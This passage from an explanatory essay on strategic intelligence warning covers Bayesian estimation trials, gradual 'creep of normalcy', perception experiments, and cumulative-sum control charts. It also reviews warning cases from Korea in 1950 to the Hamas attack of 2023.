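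No attack came, so the lower estimates were nearer the truth. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate had always been lower than the analyst's own. For the sixth, who had started at 85 percent, it was always higher. The rule could only combine the judgments it was given, and this analyst had, for example, treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing as irrelevant to the chance of war, while another participant thought it a profound sign that war would not occur.

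The trial was weak evidence for the method, though Fisk counted it in the method's favor. When no attack comes, the lower estimate is more accurate regardless of how it was reached, so a person who wrote "zero" every week would have beaten all six analysts. Supporters expected the method to give higher figures than intuition before a real attack, but the trial could not test that because no attack came in September 1969. The better argument for the method was that it worked as "a kind of accounting system." At the start, the analysts had accused one another of ignoring important facts, and nobody could tell who had considered what. By the end, they had a record and were all at least considering the same events.

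The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the rule in regular reports for officials. According to Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, the reports covered a possible North Vietnamese offensive in 1974, fighting between the Soviet Union and China from the summer of that year, and war between Israel and its neighbors from autumn 1974 to June 1976. Analysts from several offices submitted items on the first day, and a coordinator combined them into one list. Each analyst then rated the items independently by the next day. Printing usually took another two days.

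In one simplified example, an analyst begins with a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning a major attack on Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the minister would be 99 percent likely to say this if Israel were planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it were not, because a finance minister may well talk that way anyway. The statement raises the analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack to 12 percent.

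Schweitzer thought the procedure kept the latest or most visible item from dominating the result, since several small items could outweigh a large one. Its estimates also moved away from 50–50 sooner than the analysts' own judgments did. But the wars in question did not break out while the reports were running, so the successful forecasts were that no war would occur. Zlotnick had foreseen this difficulty. The present state of affairs continues on most days, so the CIA would need a great many live trials to include the few surprises that could show whether the method gave better warning.

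Old evidence was also a problem for the regular reports, because a question about the next 30 days covers a different period as time passes, and a government's promise in January may mean little by June. The office therefore dropped older ratings and recalculated from a fixed period of recent evidence. That suits promises and speeches, but it could discard evidence that a cumulative record is supposed to keep, such as a report of fuel stored in a forest in March, which is still there in June unless someone has moved it.

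### Disputed inputs and deception

Grabo saw merit in making analysts take a problem apart, examine each indication and explain why they disagreed. She cared much less whether the answer was 65 or 75 percent, and she thought analysts could get most of the benefit without mathematics.

She doubted that the calculation would settle serious disputes. An order-of-battle analyst would leave out an unconfirmed troop movement that a warning analyst thought essential. Two groups could apply the rule correctly to different lists of indications, and their results would only restate their disagreement in numbers. In a live crisis, they might not have time to do the calculation at all.

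Analysts could also work backward from the result they wanted. Grabo reported the objection that someone whose ratios produced uncomfortably high odds would lower the ratios until the odds felt right. In Schweitzer's project, a few participants occasionally did adjust their ratings to reach a result they had already chosen. The early charts put each analyst's name beside a calculated line, so the organizers removed the names and gave the analysts a separate chart, with names, for their hunches. This reduced the problem because the participants cared about being seen to hold an opinion, but a crisis would give them stronger reasons to adjust their ratings.

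Deception worried her more. An analyst who recognizes it may have to reject a whole set of apparently reliable reports, or decide that they mean the opposite of what they seem to mean. Rating each item separately makes that harder. If Varnia's intelligence service plants eight reassuring stories through eight different people, the analyst may give each story a modest ratio against an attack and multiply the ratios, without knowing that one office wrote all eight.

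Grabo advised analysts to put aside material of doubtful origin, build a small base of facts from sources with no reason to deceive, and judge everything else against it. Above all, she told them to watch the military hardware, since an attacker must eventually use it. This approach gives some protection against planted stories, but it can also exclude true ones. She acknowledged that rumors were often valuable signs of real events, and that analysts often could not trace their origin in a crisis.

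## How gradual change escapes notice, and how a long record shows it

An analyst who watches military hardware, as Grabo advised, can still miss a buildup if it is slow enough. Suppose Varnia has held its annual exercise about 40 kilometers from the river for many years. Then the army moves it to 35 kilometers, and in the next three years to 31, 26 and 22. Each year's bulletin can accurately report that the exercise was slightly closer to the river than the year before. The site has always varied by a few kilometers, so no single move stands out. But the army now trains at little more than half the old distance, and an analyst who joined the office two years ago thinks 31 kilometers is normal.

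Proctor reports that warning professionals call it the "creep of normalcy" when gradual change escapes notice. It can happen without anyone planning it. If protests in a country have grown for years without bringing down the government, people monitoring them may ask why this week should be any different. Proctor cites the intelligence failure in Iran, which Jervis reviewed, as an example.

A government can also create the effect on purpose. It might keep adding to the forces permanently stationed near a border, or hold high-readiness exercises so often that they become routine. Its neighbor must then either accept that preparations for an attack will be harder to tell from normal activity, or pay to keep its own forces on alert.

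### Changing faces and blurred pictures

After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, American intelligence agencies reviewed their own performance. Analysts told the reviewers that they had often worked from "the day's take, hastily comparing it with material received the previous day." Richards Heuer quotes the review in the "Perception" chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), most of which he wrote as articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He uses experiments on eyesight to explain why small daily additions of information seldom change anyone's mind.

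One of Heuer's examples is Gerald Fisher's 1967 series of drawings, which change almost imperceptibly from a man into a woman. People who see only a certain drawing from the middle are equally likely to call it a man or a woman. People who start at the man's end keep seeing a man long after someone who hadn't seen the earlier drawings would see a woman, and the same happens in reverse. He concluded that people fit new information into the image they already have, and that an analyst new to a country may therefore notice something that a colleague with ten years' experience has overlooked.

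Heuer gives no sample size or error rates for the drawings, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect is. A newcomer's advantage is also limited. Someone who sees only the last drawing will recognize a woman, but needs the earlier drawings to learn that the series began with a man.

Heuer's other main example is an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter (1964), which *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. Viewers watched eight color slides of ordinary subjects, such as a dog on grass, slowly come into focus. The projector stopped before the focus was perfect, and the viewers then reported what they saw. The pictures started at one of three degrees of blur and took 13, 35 or 122 seconds to sharpen. The more blurred a picture was at the start, the less likely viewers were to identify it at the end, although every picture finished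 at the same degree of focus. In a related experiment, people who watched pictures go from moderate to extreme blur did far better than people who watched them go from extreme to moderate.

Bruner and Potter thought viewers guessed early and kept the guess until something plainly contradicted it. Heuer saw a parallel with analysts, who start following a problem while the evidence is poor. An official who first looks at the problem months later, when the evidence is better, may see it more accurately. Heuer advised managers to support studies that re-examine important questions from the ground up.

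Later research gives reasons for caution about the parallel. Rohrlich and colleagues ran seven experiments and found that blurring a picture delayed recognition, even when people saw the blurred version for only a tenth of a second. Breaking the picture into fragments did not delay it significantly. They think blurring causes a delay because viewers first organize the parts of the image wrongly. In an earlier study, for example, viewers took the shadow under a black puppy for part of its body and guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Intelligence reports may resemble fragments more than a blur, in which case the effect on analysts could be weaker than Heuer supposed. The dog in the slide also stays the same throughout, so the slide experiment concerns evidence that slowly improves, while the drawings come closer to the problem of an adversary that slowly changes.

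### A warming town and its lake

People may also overlook or misjudge a trend even when they can see the whole record. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of experiments about a fictional town with cold winters. The researchers recruited 799 Americans and kept 766 after excluding inattentive participants. About half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw only whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

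On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and those who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The difference was modest, at 0.4 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had seen no temperatures. When the researchers tested 235 other people using real records from five lakes, the averages were 6.7 for the temperature group and 7.8 for the lake group.

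In a further experiment, which helped explain the difference, the researchers asked 392 people whether the graph they saw contained a point where the pattern changed markedly. Of those who saw the lake record, 73 percent said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the temperatures. Neither kind of graph contained a sudden change, because the researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change. Temperatures go up and down from year to year, so a reader can put a slow rise down to ordinary variation. A lake that used to freeze in most winters and now rarely freezes looks as if it has passed from one period into another. The researchers' statistical model, which calculated the most probable date of a break, made much the same mistake. The researchers also found that the emotional pull of a lake that no longer freezes explained part of the effect when the trend was unclear.

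A warning office could use this finding by recording whether each of Varnia's exercises included bridge-building units. A change from no to yes is easier to notice than a slow rise in the number of engineers. But a yes-or-no record may wrongly suggest that Varnia's leaders made a sudden decision in a particular year. Liu and colleagues recommend showing yes-or-no graphs alongside graphs of the numbers where possible.

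The participants saw 80 years of data in about two minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that people might judge the same data differently if they received it gradually. In another of the experiments, people who saw either graph rated the effect of climate change higher than people who saw no climate data. This is some evidence that a long record helps when somebody presents it, but it does not show how many people would have noticed the warming from one winter to the next.

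### Adding up small differences

Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment. The methods that engineers use to catch it are not Grabo's, but they make it possible to measure what a long record adds. A *control chart* compares regular measurements with a normal average. The usual kind, named after the American engineer Walter Shewhart, tests each observation alone and gives an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from that average. (The standard deviation measures how widely observations normally scatter.) In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that carries part of each observation forward:

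S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is the number of standard deviations by which the new observation exceeds the normal average. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary variation from piling up. If the result is negative, S goes back to zero. The chart gives an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, advises setting k at half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is therefore 0.5, and a common choice for h is 5.

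Suppose an average of 40 supply trains a month have reached Varnia's depot near the river over several years, with a standard deviation of 4. A month with 44 trains then has an x of 1. The table shows the next ten months.

| Month | Trains | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 44 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 46 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 44 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 42 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
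| 8 | 48 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 46 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

In month 8, S is 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.5, or 3.0. It passes the limit of 5 in month 10. Testing each month alone would give no alarm, because no month has more than 52 trains. Comparing each month with the one before would show five falls and four rises. Yet in the last six months the depot received 36 more trains than usual. S was last at zero in month 4, so the increase probably began around month 5, and the analyst can look in the chronology for a decision from about that time.

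The chronology alone would not have revealed the increase, because a month with 44 trains is too ordinary to be recorded there. To find a slow trend, an office also has to keep a regular count, even in dull months.

A single series could have been chosen because it makes the method look good, so statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. JMP, which makes statistical software, gives these figures for a chart that tests each observation alone and for a cumulative sum chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Both charts test for falls as well as rises.

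| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Each observation alone | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum signals a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations, compared with 44 for the ordinary chart, and gives fewer false alarms. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains why the ordinary chart gives a false alarm about every 370 observations. When nothing has changed, an observation has a 0.00135 chance of falling beyond each limit, or 0.0027 in all, and 1 divided by 0.0027 is about 370. An analyst who cares only about rises can ignore alarms for falls, which doubles the interval between false alarms to about 741 observations for the ordinary chart and 931 for the cumulative sum.

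The cumulative sum is slightly slower to catch a very large shift, so an office would do well to use both charts. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a small k suits small shifts but makes the chart slow to react to large ones. The user can also start S at half of h instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, this shortens the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 observations to 6, but it also shortens the interval between false alarms from 465 observations to 430. Like giving an attack higher starting odds in Bayes' rule, it makes sense only if the analyst already has a reason for suspicion.

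These run lengths apply to a small, sudden shift that lasts. The comparison is similar for a steady drift. If the number of trains rises by exactly one a month from 40, S passes 5 in month 8, while a chart that tests each month separately gives no alarm until month 13.

The figures in the table assume a known average and standard deviation, and observations that do not influence one another. Intelligence data rarely meet these assumptions. An analyst may have only two years of counts to estimate what is normal, and one busy month at a depot often leads to another. Tracking many series also produces more false alarms. If an office keeps monthly cumulative sums for 50 unrelated series, it will get a false alarm about every nine months even when all the assumptions hold. An alarm is a reason to check what the trains are carrying, which may be something harmless such as cement.

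### Which past to compare with

The cumulative sum in the table works because its baseline stays at 40. Suppose instead that the analyst compares each month with the average of the previous three, and that the number of trains keeps rising by one a month. The average rises too, so each new month is only two trains, or half a standard deviation, above it. This equals the allowance k, so S stays at zero. After four years, 88 trains a month are reaching the depot, more than twice the original number. The latest month still looks normal compared with the moving average, although it is 12 standard deviations above the fixed baseline.

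A longer moving average helps. With a 12-month average as the baseline, each new month would be 6.5 trains above it, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The ordinary chart would still not flag this, but a cumulative sum would within a few months.

Fixed baselines have the opposite weakness. If a mine opens near the depot and brings in ten extra trains a month, a baseline from before the mine will cause repeated alarms, and analysts will learn to ignore them. The office should then change the baseline and record the date, the reason and the old figure, so that a later analyst can check whether the mine explains the extra traffic. Age alone is a poor reason to change a baseline, because changing it for that reason is how 31 kilometers came to be treated as normal.

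Regular events such as exercises need their own baseline, because comparing a month with an exercise to a quiet month would be misleading. Analysts therefore usually compare an exercise with the previous year's. Proctor describes a threat that rises and falls each year while the exercises become more intense or realistic. Each exercise resembles the one before, and the repetition provides cover for an attack. Analysts would see the change if they compared the latest exercise with the earliest one on file as well as with last year's.

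### How often to look, and what to plot

Frequent comparisons can make a slow trend harder to notice. If the number of trains grows by one a month, that growth is small compared with the chance differences between neighboring months, which have a standard deviation of about 5.7 trains. Between two months a year apart, the trend adds 12 trains, about twice that standard deviation. Comparing the averages of two successive years keeps the 12-train increase but reduces the standard deviation of the chance differences to 1.6.

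The yearly comparison is much clearer, but the analyst has to wait two years for it. A monthly check can catch a sudden jump in the meantime. Run lengths are measured in observations, not days. Ten observations take ten days for a daily train count but ten years for an annual exercise, so a cumulative sum is little use for events that happen once a year. For those, it is better to track something analysts can observe more often, such as fuel deliveries to the exercise area.

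What the analyst plots matters as much as how often. Suppose Varnia adds 1,000 tons of fuel a month to its stocks near the river. A graph of the stock climbs steadily, and its *level* shows whether the army has enough fuel to cross. A graph of monthly deliveries shows the *slope*, the rate at which the stock is growing. This graph is flat, so a bulletin based on it could report normal deliveries month after month. If deliveries rise to 1,500 tons a month, the slope has changed, which may mean that someone has made a new decision.

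An office that tracks only the level of a stock can have the opposite problem. If the stock has grown at the same rate for ten years, it sets a record every month, and an official learns little from each one. To detect a new decision, the analyst should look for a departure from that steady growth, but should still report when the stock is large enough for a crossing.

Percentages can hide growth in a similar way. If deliveries rise by 10 percent a year, a graph of the growth rate is flat, even though each year's increase in tons is larger than the last and deliveries double in a little over seven years.

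### Threats that build over time

Proctor makes a related distinction between a threat's proximity *in* time and its proximity *over* time. The first is how close analysts judge the threat to be now. The second is how that judgment has changed and might change next. American military warning offices, for example, use a scale on which 4 is the lowest level of concern and 1 means that a crisis is imminent. Two countries might both be at level 3 today, one after ten years at that level and the other after moving up from level 4 last month. An official who sees only today's level in a daily report might treat the two countries alike.

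Proctor objects that the standard model of these levels implies a steady advance toward a crisis. Some threats may instead approach quickly and then stay close for years, like an economy that commentators have described as a month from collapse for the past three years, and officials grow tired of the alert. A threat that stays high needs a different response from one that stays low, but daily reports on both would show no change. Other threats may remain stable for years until a shock sets off a rapid escalation. A long record is most useful for threats that build gradually, where it can show officials roughly how much time they have left to respond.

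### Limits of a trend

A count may rise because observation has improved. If Tolsk places a second observer beside the railway in month 5, it may report more trains even though traffic has stayed the same. The analyst therefore has to record changes in collection alongside the counts, and should be wary of comparing figures from before and after such a change.

Even an accurate trend in military strength does not show what a government intends to do with it. Proctor cites the nuclear standoff between NATO and the Soviet Union, when both sides could have fought at almost any time but neither had a credible intention of attacking soon. Other governments clearly want to upset the existing order but lack the means. Proctor suggests that analysts track ability and intention separately, since the danger may look close on one measure and distant on the other. The number of trains reaching the depot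 is evidence of ability. Evidence of intention has to come from elsewhere, and it may change within a day.

Proctor uses the term "conditional ripeness" for situations in which everything needed for a crisis is present but nobody can reliably forecast the trigger, such as the unexpected death of a national leader. In such cases the trend may give no warning of the break. Suppose an attack on Tolsk would require 12,000 tons of fuel, and Varnia has 8,000 and adds 1,000 a month. If deliveries continue, the army will have enough in four months. That estimate can help Tolsk decide when its defenses must be ready, but the day of an attack could depend on a shooting at the border that neither government planned.

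## What real warning cases show about the method

Grabo believed patient rereading of old reports gives better warning than close attention to new ones. Some cases support her and a few count against her. In others, analysts recognized the danger but nobody acted on their warnings, so a government can be surprised even when its analysts are right.

### Seeing, telling and acting

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) grades each warning on three dimensions, objecting that writers on intelligence tend to call warnings simply successes or failures. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether their warning reached the right officials clearly and quickly. The political dimension is whether those officials took it seriously and considered a response. Each dimension has five grades, from full success to complete failure.

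A warning can do well on one dimension and badly on another, and trying to improve one may harm another. For example, an analyst who simplifies a warning to persuade a busy minister may make it less accurate.

On this scale, a warning can succeed fully even if the attack goes ahead, as long as officials understood it in time and considered what to do. Grabo set a harder test. She thought a warning had failed if the situation called for action and the government did not act, however good the analysis was.

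### North Korea's attack, June 1950

American officials had recognized for at least three years that North Korea might try to take over the South if American troops left. By March 1950 Army Intelligence was correctly reporting that the North had built up enough strength to attack at any time, but added that it did not expect an attack for the time being. Grabo complained that nobody ever properly explained this second judgment, which largely canceled the first.

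For at least a year, about one report a month had named a day on which North Korea would attack. When another report named a date in June, analysts gave it no more weight than the earlier ones. Grabo thought they had no reason to give it more, since all the sources were doubtful, and she suspected that North Korean or Soviet intelligence had planted some or all of the reports. In terms of Bayes' rule, a report that turns up every month, whether or not an attack is coming, has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

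The June report was therefore easier to dismiss, because about a dozen earlier reports like it had been wrong. The buildup should have counted for more, since the northern army had grown stronger as the predicted attack dates passed. But the United States had decided not to defend South Korea and had given it a low priority for intelligence collection. According to a CIA study of the two Korean surprises, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had publicly described in January an American defense line that excluded Korea.

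Analysts detected some of North Korea's last deployments but mistook them for exercises. North Korea had also been issuing peace proposals for about two weeks. Grabo expected most preparations for war to look hurried, but the North Koreans had as much time as they wanted and showed no sign of haste. South Korea had often said it feared an attack, yet it had not alerted its forces when the attack came on June 25.

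### China's intervention, October and November 1950

The evidence on China was much better. By late August, American analysts had a report that the headquarters of a Chinese army group, with an estimated 80,000 men, was at Antung, just across the Yalu River from North Korea. Until mid-July the headquarters had been at Canton, in the far south of China. Some analysts already thought China was preparing to take part in the war in some form, perhaps by sending "volunteers" so that it could deny using its regular army.

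In September, United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur landed behind the North Korean army and began to drive it back. On October 3 the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China might send troops into North Korea if the UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. According to Thompson's *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)*, the State Department forwarded the threat to the Army the same day. Grabo recalled that most people dismissed it as a bluff.

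The UN forces crossed the parallel, and North Korean resistance collapsed. When President Truman and MacArthur met on Wake Island on October 15, both mistakenly believed that China was unlikely to intervene. About a week later the interagency warning committee stated that China had probably decided against open intervention. Analysts reasoned that the best time for China to intervene had been earlier, while North Korea still held some territory to defend. This argument was sensible, but it gave no reason to think that the armies in Manchuria had withdrawn.

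Grabo dates the first contact with Chinese troops to about October 26. Vanderpool's *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, a history based on communications intelligence, dates it to October 25, when four Chinese armies attacked and MacArthur's units withdrew to defensive positions. The Chinese trapped an American unit at Unsan and then stopped. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* compares this with China's war against India in 1962, when Chinese forces also attacked, halted and attacked again.

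The pause lasted about a month, but the accumulated evidence increasingly suggested that China would go further. UN forces had taken Chinese prisoners and identified Chinese units. In early November, Chinese and other Communist propaganda switched to all-out support for North Korea. Numerous reports described preparations for war throughout the Chinese mainland. Someone who read only the latest reports could still have concluded that China had made its point and would go no further.

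Even analysts who expected an offensive had almost no evidence of when it would begin, and the delay puzzled them. They also had to deal with a mass of false and contradictory reports, many of them from "paper mills," private suppliers in the Far East who invented intelligence to sell. Grabo thought people who investigated the failure had paid far too little attention to these reports.

On November 15 the interagency committee reached a new judgment, which Grabo considered a substantial warning that China would probably intervene on a large scale, though she admitted it could have been clearer and louder. The next day, MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo compared the situation to the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, where "overpowering the enemy was only half of the battle" (Cohen, 1988, *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*). The UN armies were then preparing a final push to the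 Yalu, which officials in Washington and Tokyo hoped would end the war.

On November 24 MacArthur told the American ambassador in Seoul that there were only 25,000 Chinese troops in Korea. The real number was closer to 300,000. He then flew along the Yalu to look and sent Washington a report that dismissed the danger. Within three days the Chinese armies attacked and routed the US Eighth Army.

Nobody had halted the advance or prepared defenses against a Chinese attack. According to the CIA study, MacArthur knew little about Chinese Communist forces and was known for his low opinion of Chinese soldiers, which his command came to share. Grabo thought one staff officer who convinced MacArthur in time could have done more than any judgment in Washington. She also admitted that nobody could say who had read the committee's warning or how many readers had believed it.

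The warning of November 15 is probably the best evidence in these cases for cumulative analysis. But about three weeks earlier the same committee had been wrong, even though it already had the reports of the buildup in Manchuria and Zhou's threat. The main change by November 15 was new information, especially the contact with Chinese troops. A supporter of the method could reply that the committee had not really followed it in October, because it let a few quiet weeks outweigh months of military preparation. That may be true, but if supporters credit the method with every correct judgment and blame every mistake on a failure to follow it, no case could count against it.

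### Did analysts foresee both Korean attacks?

Grabo began *Anticipating Surprise* with a story about a meeting of intelligence officers. One recalled that analysts using the indications method had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because nobody had believed them. Grabo enjoyed the unintended joke and added that the method had a "demonstrably good record" in these and other crises.

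Later in the same book, she called the June 1950 attack one of the few true surprise attacks of the century. She wrote that Americans "were not even alerted to the possibility of the attack when it occurred."

The two accounts are partly compatible. Grabo explained that some analysts did predict a North Korean attack, though not necessarily in June. They considered this a minor danger compared with possible Communist attacks in Europe and elsewhere in the Far East. They also believed that the United States would do nothing about an attack on South Korea, so they saw no urgency in warning of one. They therefore mentioned it so little that their prediction, though perhaps correct, hardly served as a warning.

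It is also hard to know how much credit the prediction deserves. Grabo did not identify the analysts or quote what they wrote. She said Korea was only one of many places where they thought the Communist states might strike, which makes their forecast much weaker than if they had named South Korea alone.

The warning committee was wrong about the Chinese intervention in the third week of October but correct in mid-November, after the first Chinese attacks and before the main offensive. Some individual analysts may have been right earlier, but this is difficult to check because minority views leave few official records.

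### Berlin, August 1961

The closing of the border inside Berlin is a harder case for Grabo because analysts did read the evidence carefully. Huge numbers of refugees were leaving East Germany by traveling into East Berlin and crossing to the western half of the city. East Germany's leaders could stop them either by closing the line between East and West Berlin or by cutting East Berlin off from the surrounding East German countryside.

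The available indications suggested that the East Germans would cut Berlin off from the surrounding countryside. That would have been less drastic and would not have violated the agreements among the four occupying powers, but it would also have been less effective. In the early hours of August 13, the East Germans closed the border between East and West Berlin instead. Warning analysts often complained that others had overlooked their evidence, but Grabo wrote that in this case they would struggle to find any that had been ignored.

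More rereading would probably not have helped, since the reports needed to tell the two plans apart were missing. Asking which plan would work might have helped, because a government desperate to keep its people had a good reason to choose the more effective one, even at the risk of a confrontation. Grabo wrote elsewhere that the closure had really been very probable and that "we did not know this," though it is easy to call an event probable after it has happened.

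### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, after massing troops near the cease-fire lines. In late September King Hussein of Jordan had warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that war was possible. In the last days before the attack, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Egypt said its troops were on an exercise, as they had been in previous years.

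In the spring Israel had taken expensive precautions against an attack that did not come. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely then, so his opinion carried more weight when he again judged it unlikely in the autumn.

Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, concluded in 1974 that officers had held to this assumption too stubbornly. Analysts in Washington, who habitually compared each day's reports only with the previous day's, did no better at predicting the war.

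Grabo suggested five questions for judging whether a state will go to war. Are its leaders committed to a particular goal? Could force achieve that goal, at least in part? Is the army strong enough? Have the other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? For Egypt in 1973, most analysts would have said yes to the questions about commitment, the use of force and other options, but no to those about strength and risk.

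Grabo thought the Israelis were largely right that Egypt could not defeat them, but wrong to think its troops could not even cross the Suez Canal. Their greater mistake was to misjudge what President Anwar Sadat wanted. Sadat correctly judged that even an attack that failed militarily would bring the political result he sought. An Israeli analyst could have read every file on the Egyptian army and become more confident that Egypt would not attack, because the files confirmed that Egypt was weaker.

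Early on October 6, a well-placed Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, told Israel that the attack would come that day. Israel ordered a general mobilization that morning, but it needed days to bring all its reserves to the front. Israeli leaders expected the attack around sunset, but it began at about two in the afternoon. Ikani points out that the leaders had been reluctant to mobilize partly because mobilizing would damage the economy and might push Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

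### Ukraine, 2022

The American warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine went much better. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, withdrawn some of them, and started a larger buildup in the autumn. In January 2022 American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. They also had secret intelligence about Russian plans.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the latest news was sometimes reassuring. On February 15 Russia announced that some of its troops were returning to their bases. The next day, which press reports had named as a likely date for an attack, passed without one. American officials kept up their warning because they saw no real withdrawal, and Russia invaded on February 24.

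Ikani counts this as a warning success. American agencies had described the coming attack in great detail and expected President Vladimir Putin to decide at the last minute. The Biden administration fully accepted their judgment. It could not stop the invasion, but it had time to share intelligence, send weapons and prepare sanctions with its allies.

Officials in Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced despite repeated American warnings. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a difficult journey out by road. Ikani blames some of this disbelief on the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier and on American surprise at the fall of Kabul in 2021. French military leaders later said they had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia.

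The Ukraine case supports Grabo's advice to pay more attention to whether an army is standing down than to the predicted date of attack. But the United States had both a long record of the buildup and excellent secret sources, so we cannot tell from this case which contributed more to the warning. Many American analysts also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days of the invasion.

### The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023

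Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. An officer in the division responsible for Gaza thought the scenario was unrealistic.

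In February 2025, the Israeli army published the main findings of its inquiry into the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The army had long believed that Hamas wanted to avoid a major war and could not carry out its attack plan. The night before the attack, Israeli officers learned that Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Similar activations had occurred before without an attack, and commanders decided to wait for more information. The army was judging its own conduct, and its inquiry did not examine decisions by political leaders.

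The analyst's warning is a good example of cumulative analysis because the analyst connected a new exercise with an old document. But the record also contained earlier activations that had been false alarms, and these made the last signs easier to dismiss, as in June 1950.

### Where each warning failed

The table applies Ikani's dimensions to these cases. Only the grades for the American warning about Ukraine follow Ikani's assessment. The others are rough, and a reasonable person could grade several of them higher or lower.

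| Case | Understanding the threat | Delivering the warning | Leaders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, June 1950 | Significant failure | Significant failure | No clear warning to act on |
| China, third week of October 1950 | Complete failure | No warning to deliver | No warning to act on |
| China, mid-November 1950 | Near success | Uncertain | Complete failure |
| Berlin, August 1961 | Significant failure | No correct warning to deliver | No correct warning to act on |
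| Israel, October 1973 | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure | Moderate success or failure |
| Ukraine, as judged in Washington | Full success | Full success | Full success |
| Ukraine, as judged in Paris and Berlin | Significant failure | Full success, from Washington | Significant failure |
| Hamas, October 2023 | Significant failure | Significant failure | No clear warning to act on |

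A long record can most directly help analysts understand the threat. It may also help them explain a warning, but it would not have changed MacArthur's opinion of Chinese soldiers. Giving analysts more time to reread old files would have been a poor remedy for the failure of November 1950, because a broadly correct warning already existed.

### Erik Dahl's argument

The political scientist Erik Dahl disagrees with the usual call for more strategic warning. He argues that governments are more likely to prevent an attack when they have precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to use it. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, compared this argument with 16 recent case studies in a book edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie. The cases generally supported Dahl's argument, and none contradicted it.

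Precise intelligence helps because people can act on it. Police who know a plotter's name and address can make an arrest, but they can do little with a warning that terrorism is becoming more likely. In May 1942 American codebreakers worked out that the Japanese navy would attack Midway, an island in the Pacific, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them and had aircraft carriers waiting when the attack came in early June.

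Broad warnings have often been less useful. The committee's November 1950 judgment did not stop MacArthur's advance. In 1945 the Japanese army in Manchuria followed the Soviet buildup for months and correctly concluded that the Soviet Union could attack at any time after August 1. The army still had no immediate warning when the attack came on the night of August 8.

But precise reports are hard to recognize if leaders have already decided that an attack is unlikely. The report that named a date in June 1950 was precise, but so were the false ones before it. Grabo concluded that analysts had to judge the likelihood of an attack correctly before they could interpret such reports. Nimitz did not face this problem at Midway, because the United States was already at war with Japan and he had good reason to expect another attack. If earlier strategic warning makes leaders receptive, Dahl's requirement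 for receptive leaders already includes some of its benefit.

Proctor describes one case in which strategic and tactical warnings were both useful. A firm connected with Russia tried to buy Bergen, a Norwegian engine maker with important technology. An earlier strategic warning about such purchases had led to a legal framework for dealing with them, so the government had the power to act when tactical warnings about this sale arrived.

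Strategic warning also gives a government time. Ikani cites James Wirtz's idea that a warning loses value after a certain point, because a defense takes time to prepare. Marwan's information in October 1973 was precise about the day, and Israeli leaders acted on it, but they could not move a reserve army to two fronts in a few hours. Dahl's argument is therefore probably stronger for terrorism than for war. A terrorist plot may involve a handful of people and leave few traces until shortly before the attack, while an invasion usually requires months of visible preparation, and no arrest can stop it.

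Proctor notes that the case studies average about 14 pages and rely on public information, so they often cannot establish what an intelligence service knew or when. Some also leave unclear whether the service failed to detect the threat or policymakers failed to act.

### Hindsight and uncounted false alarms

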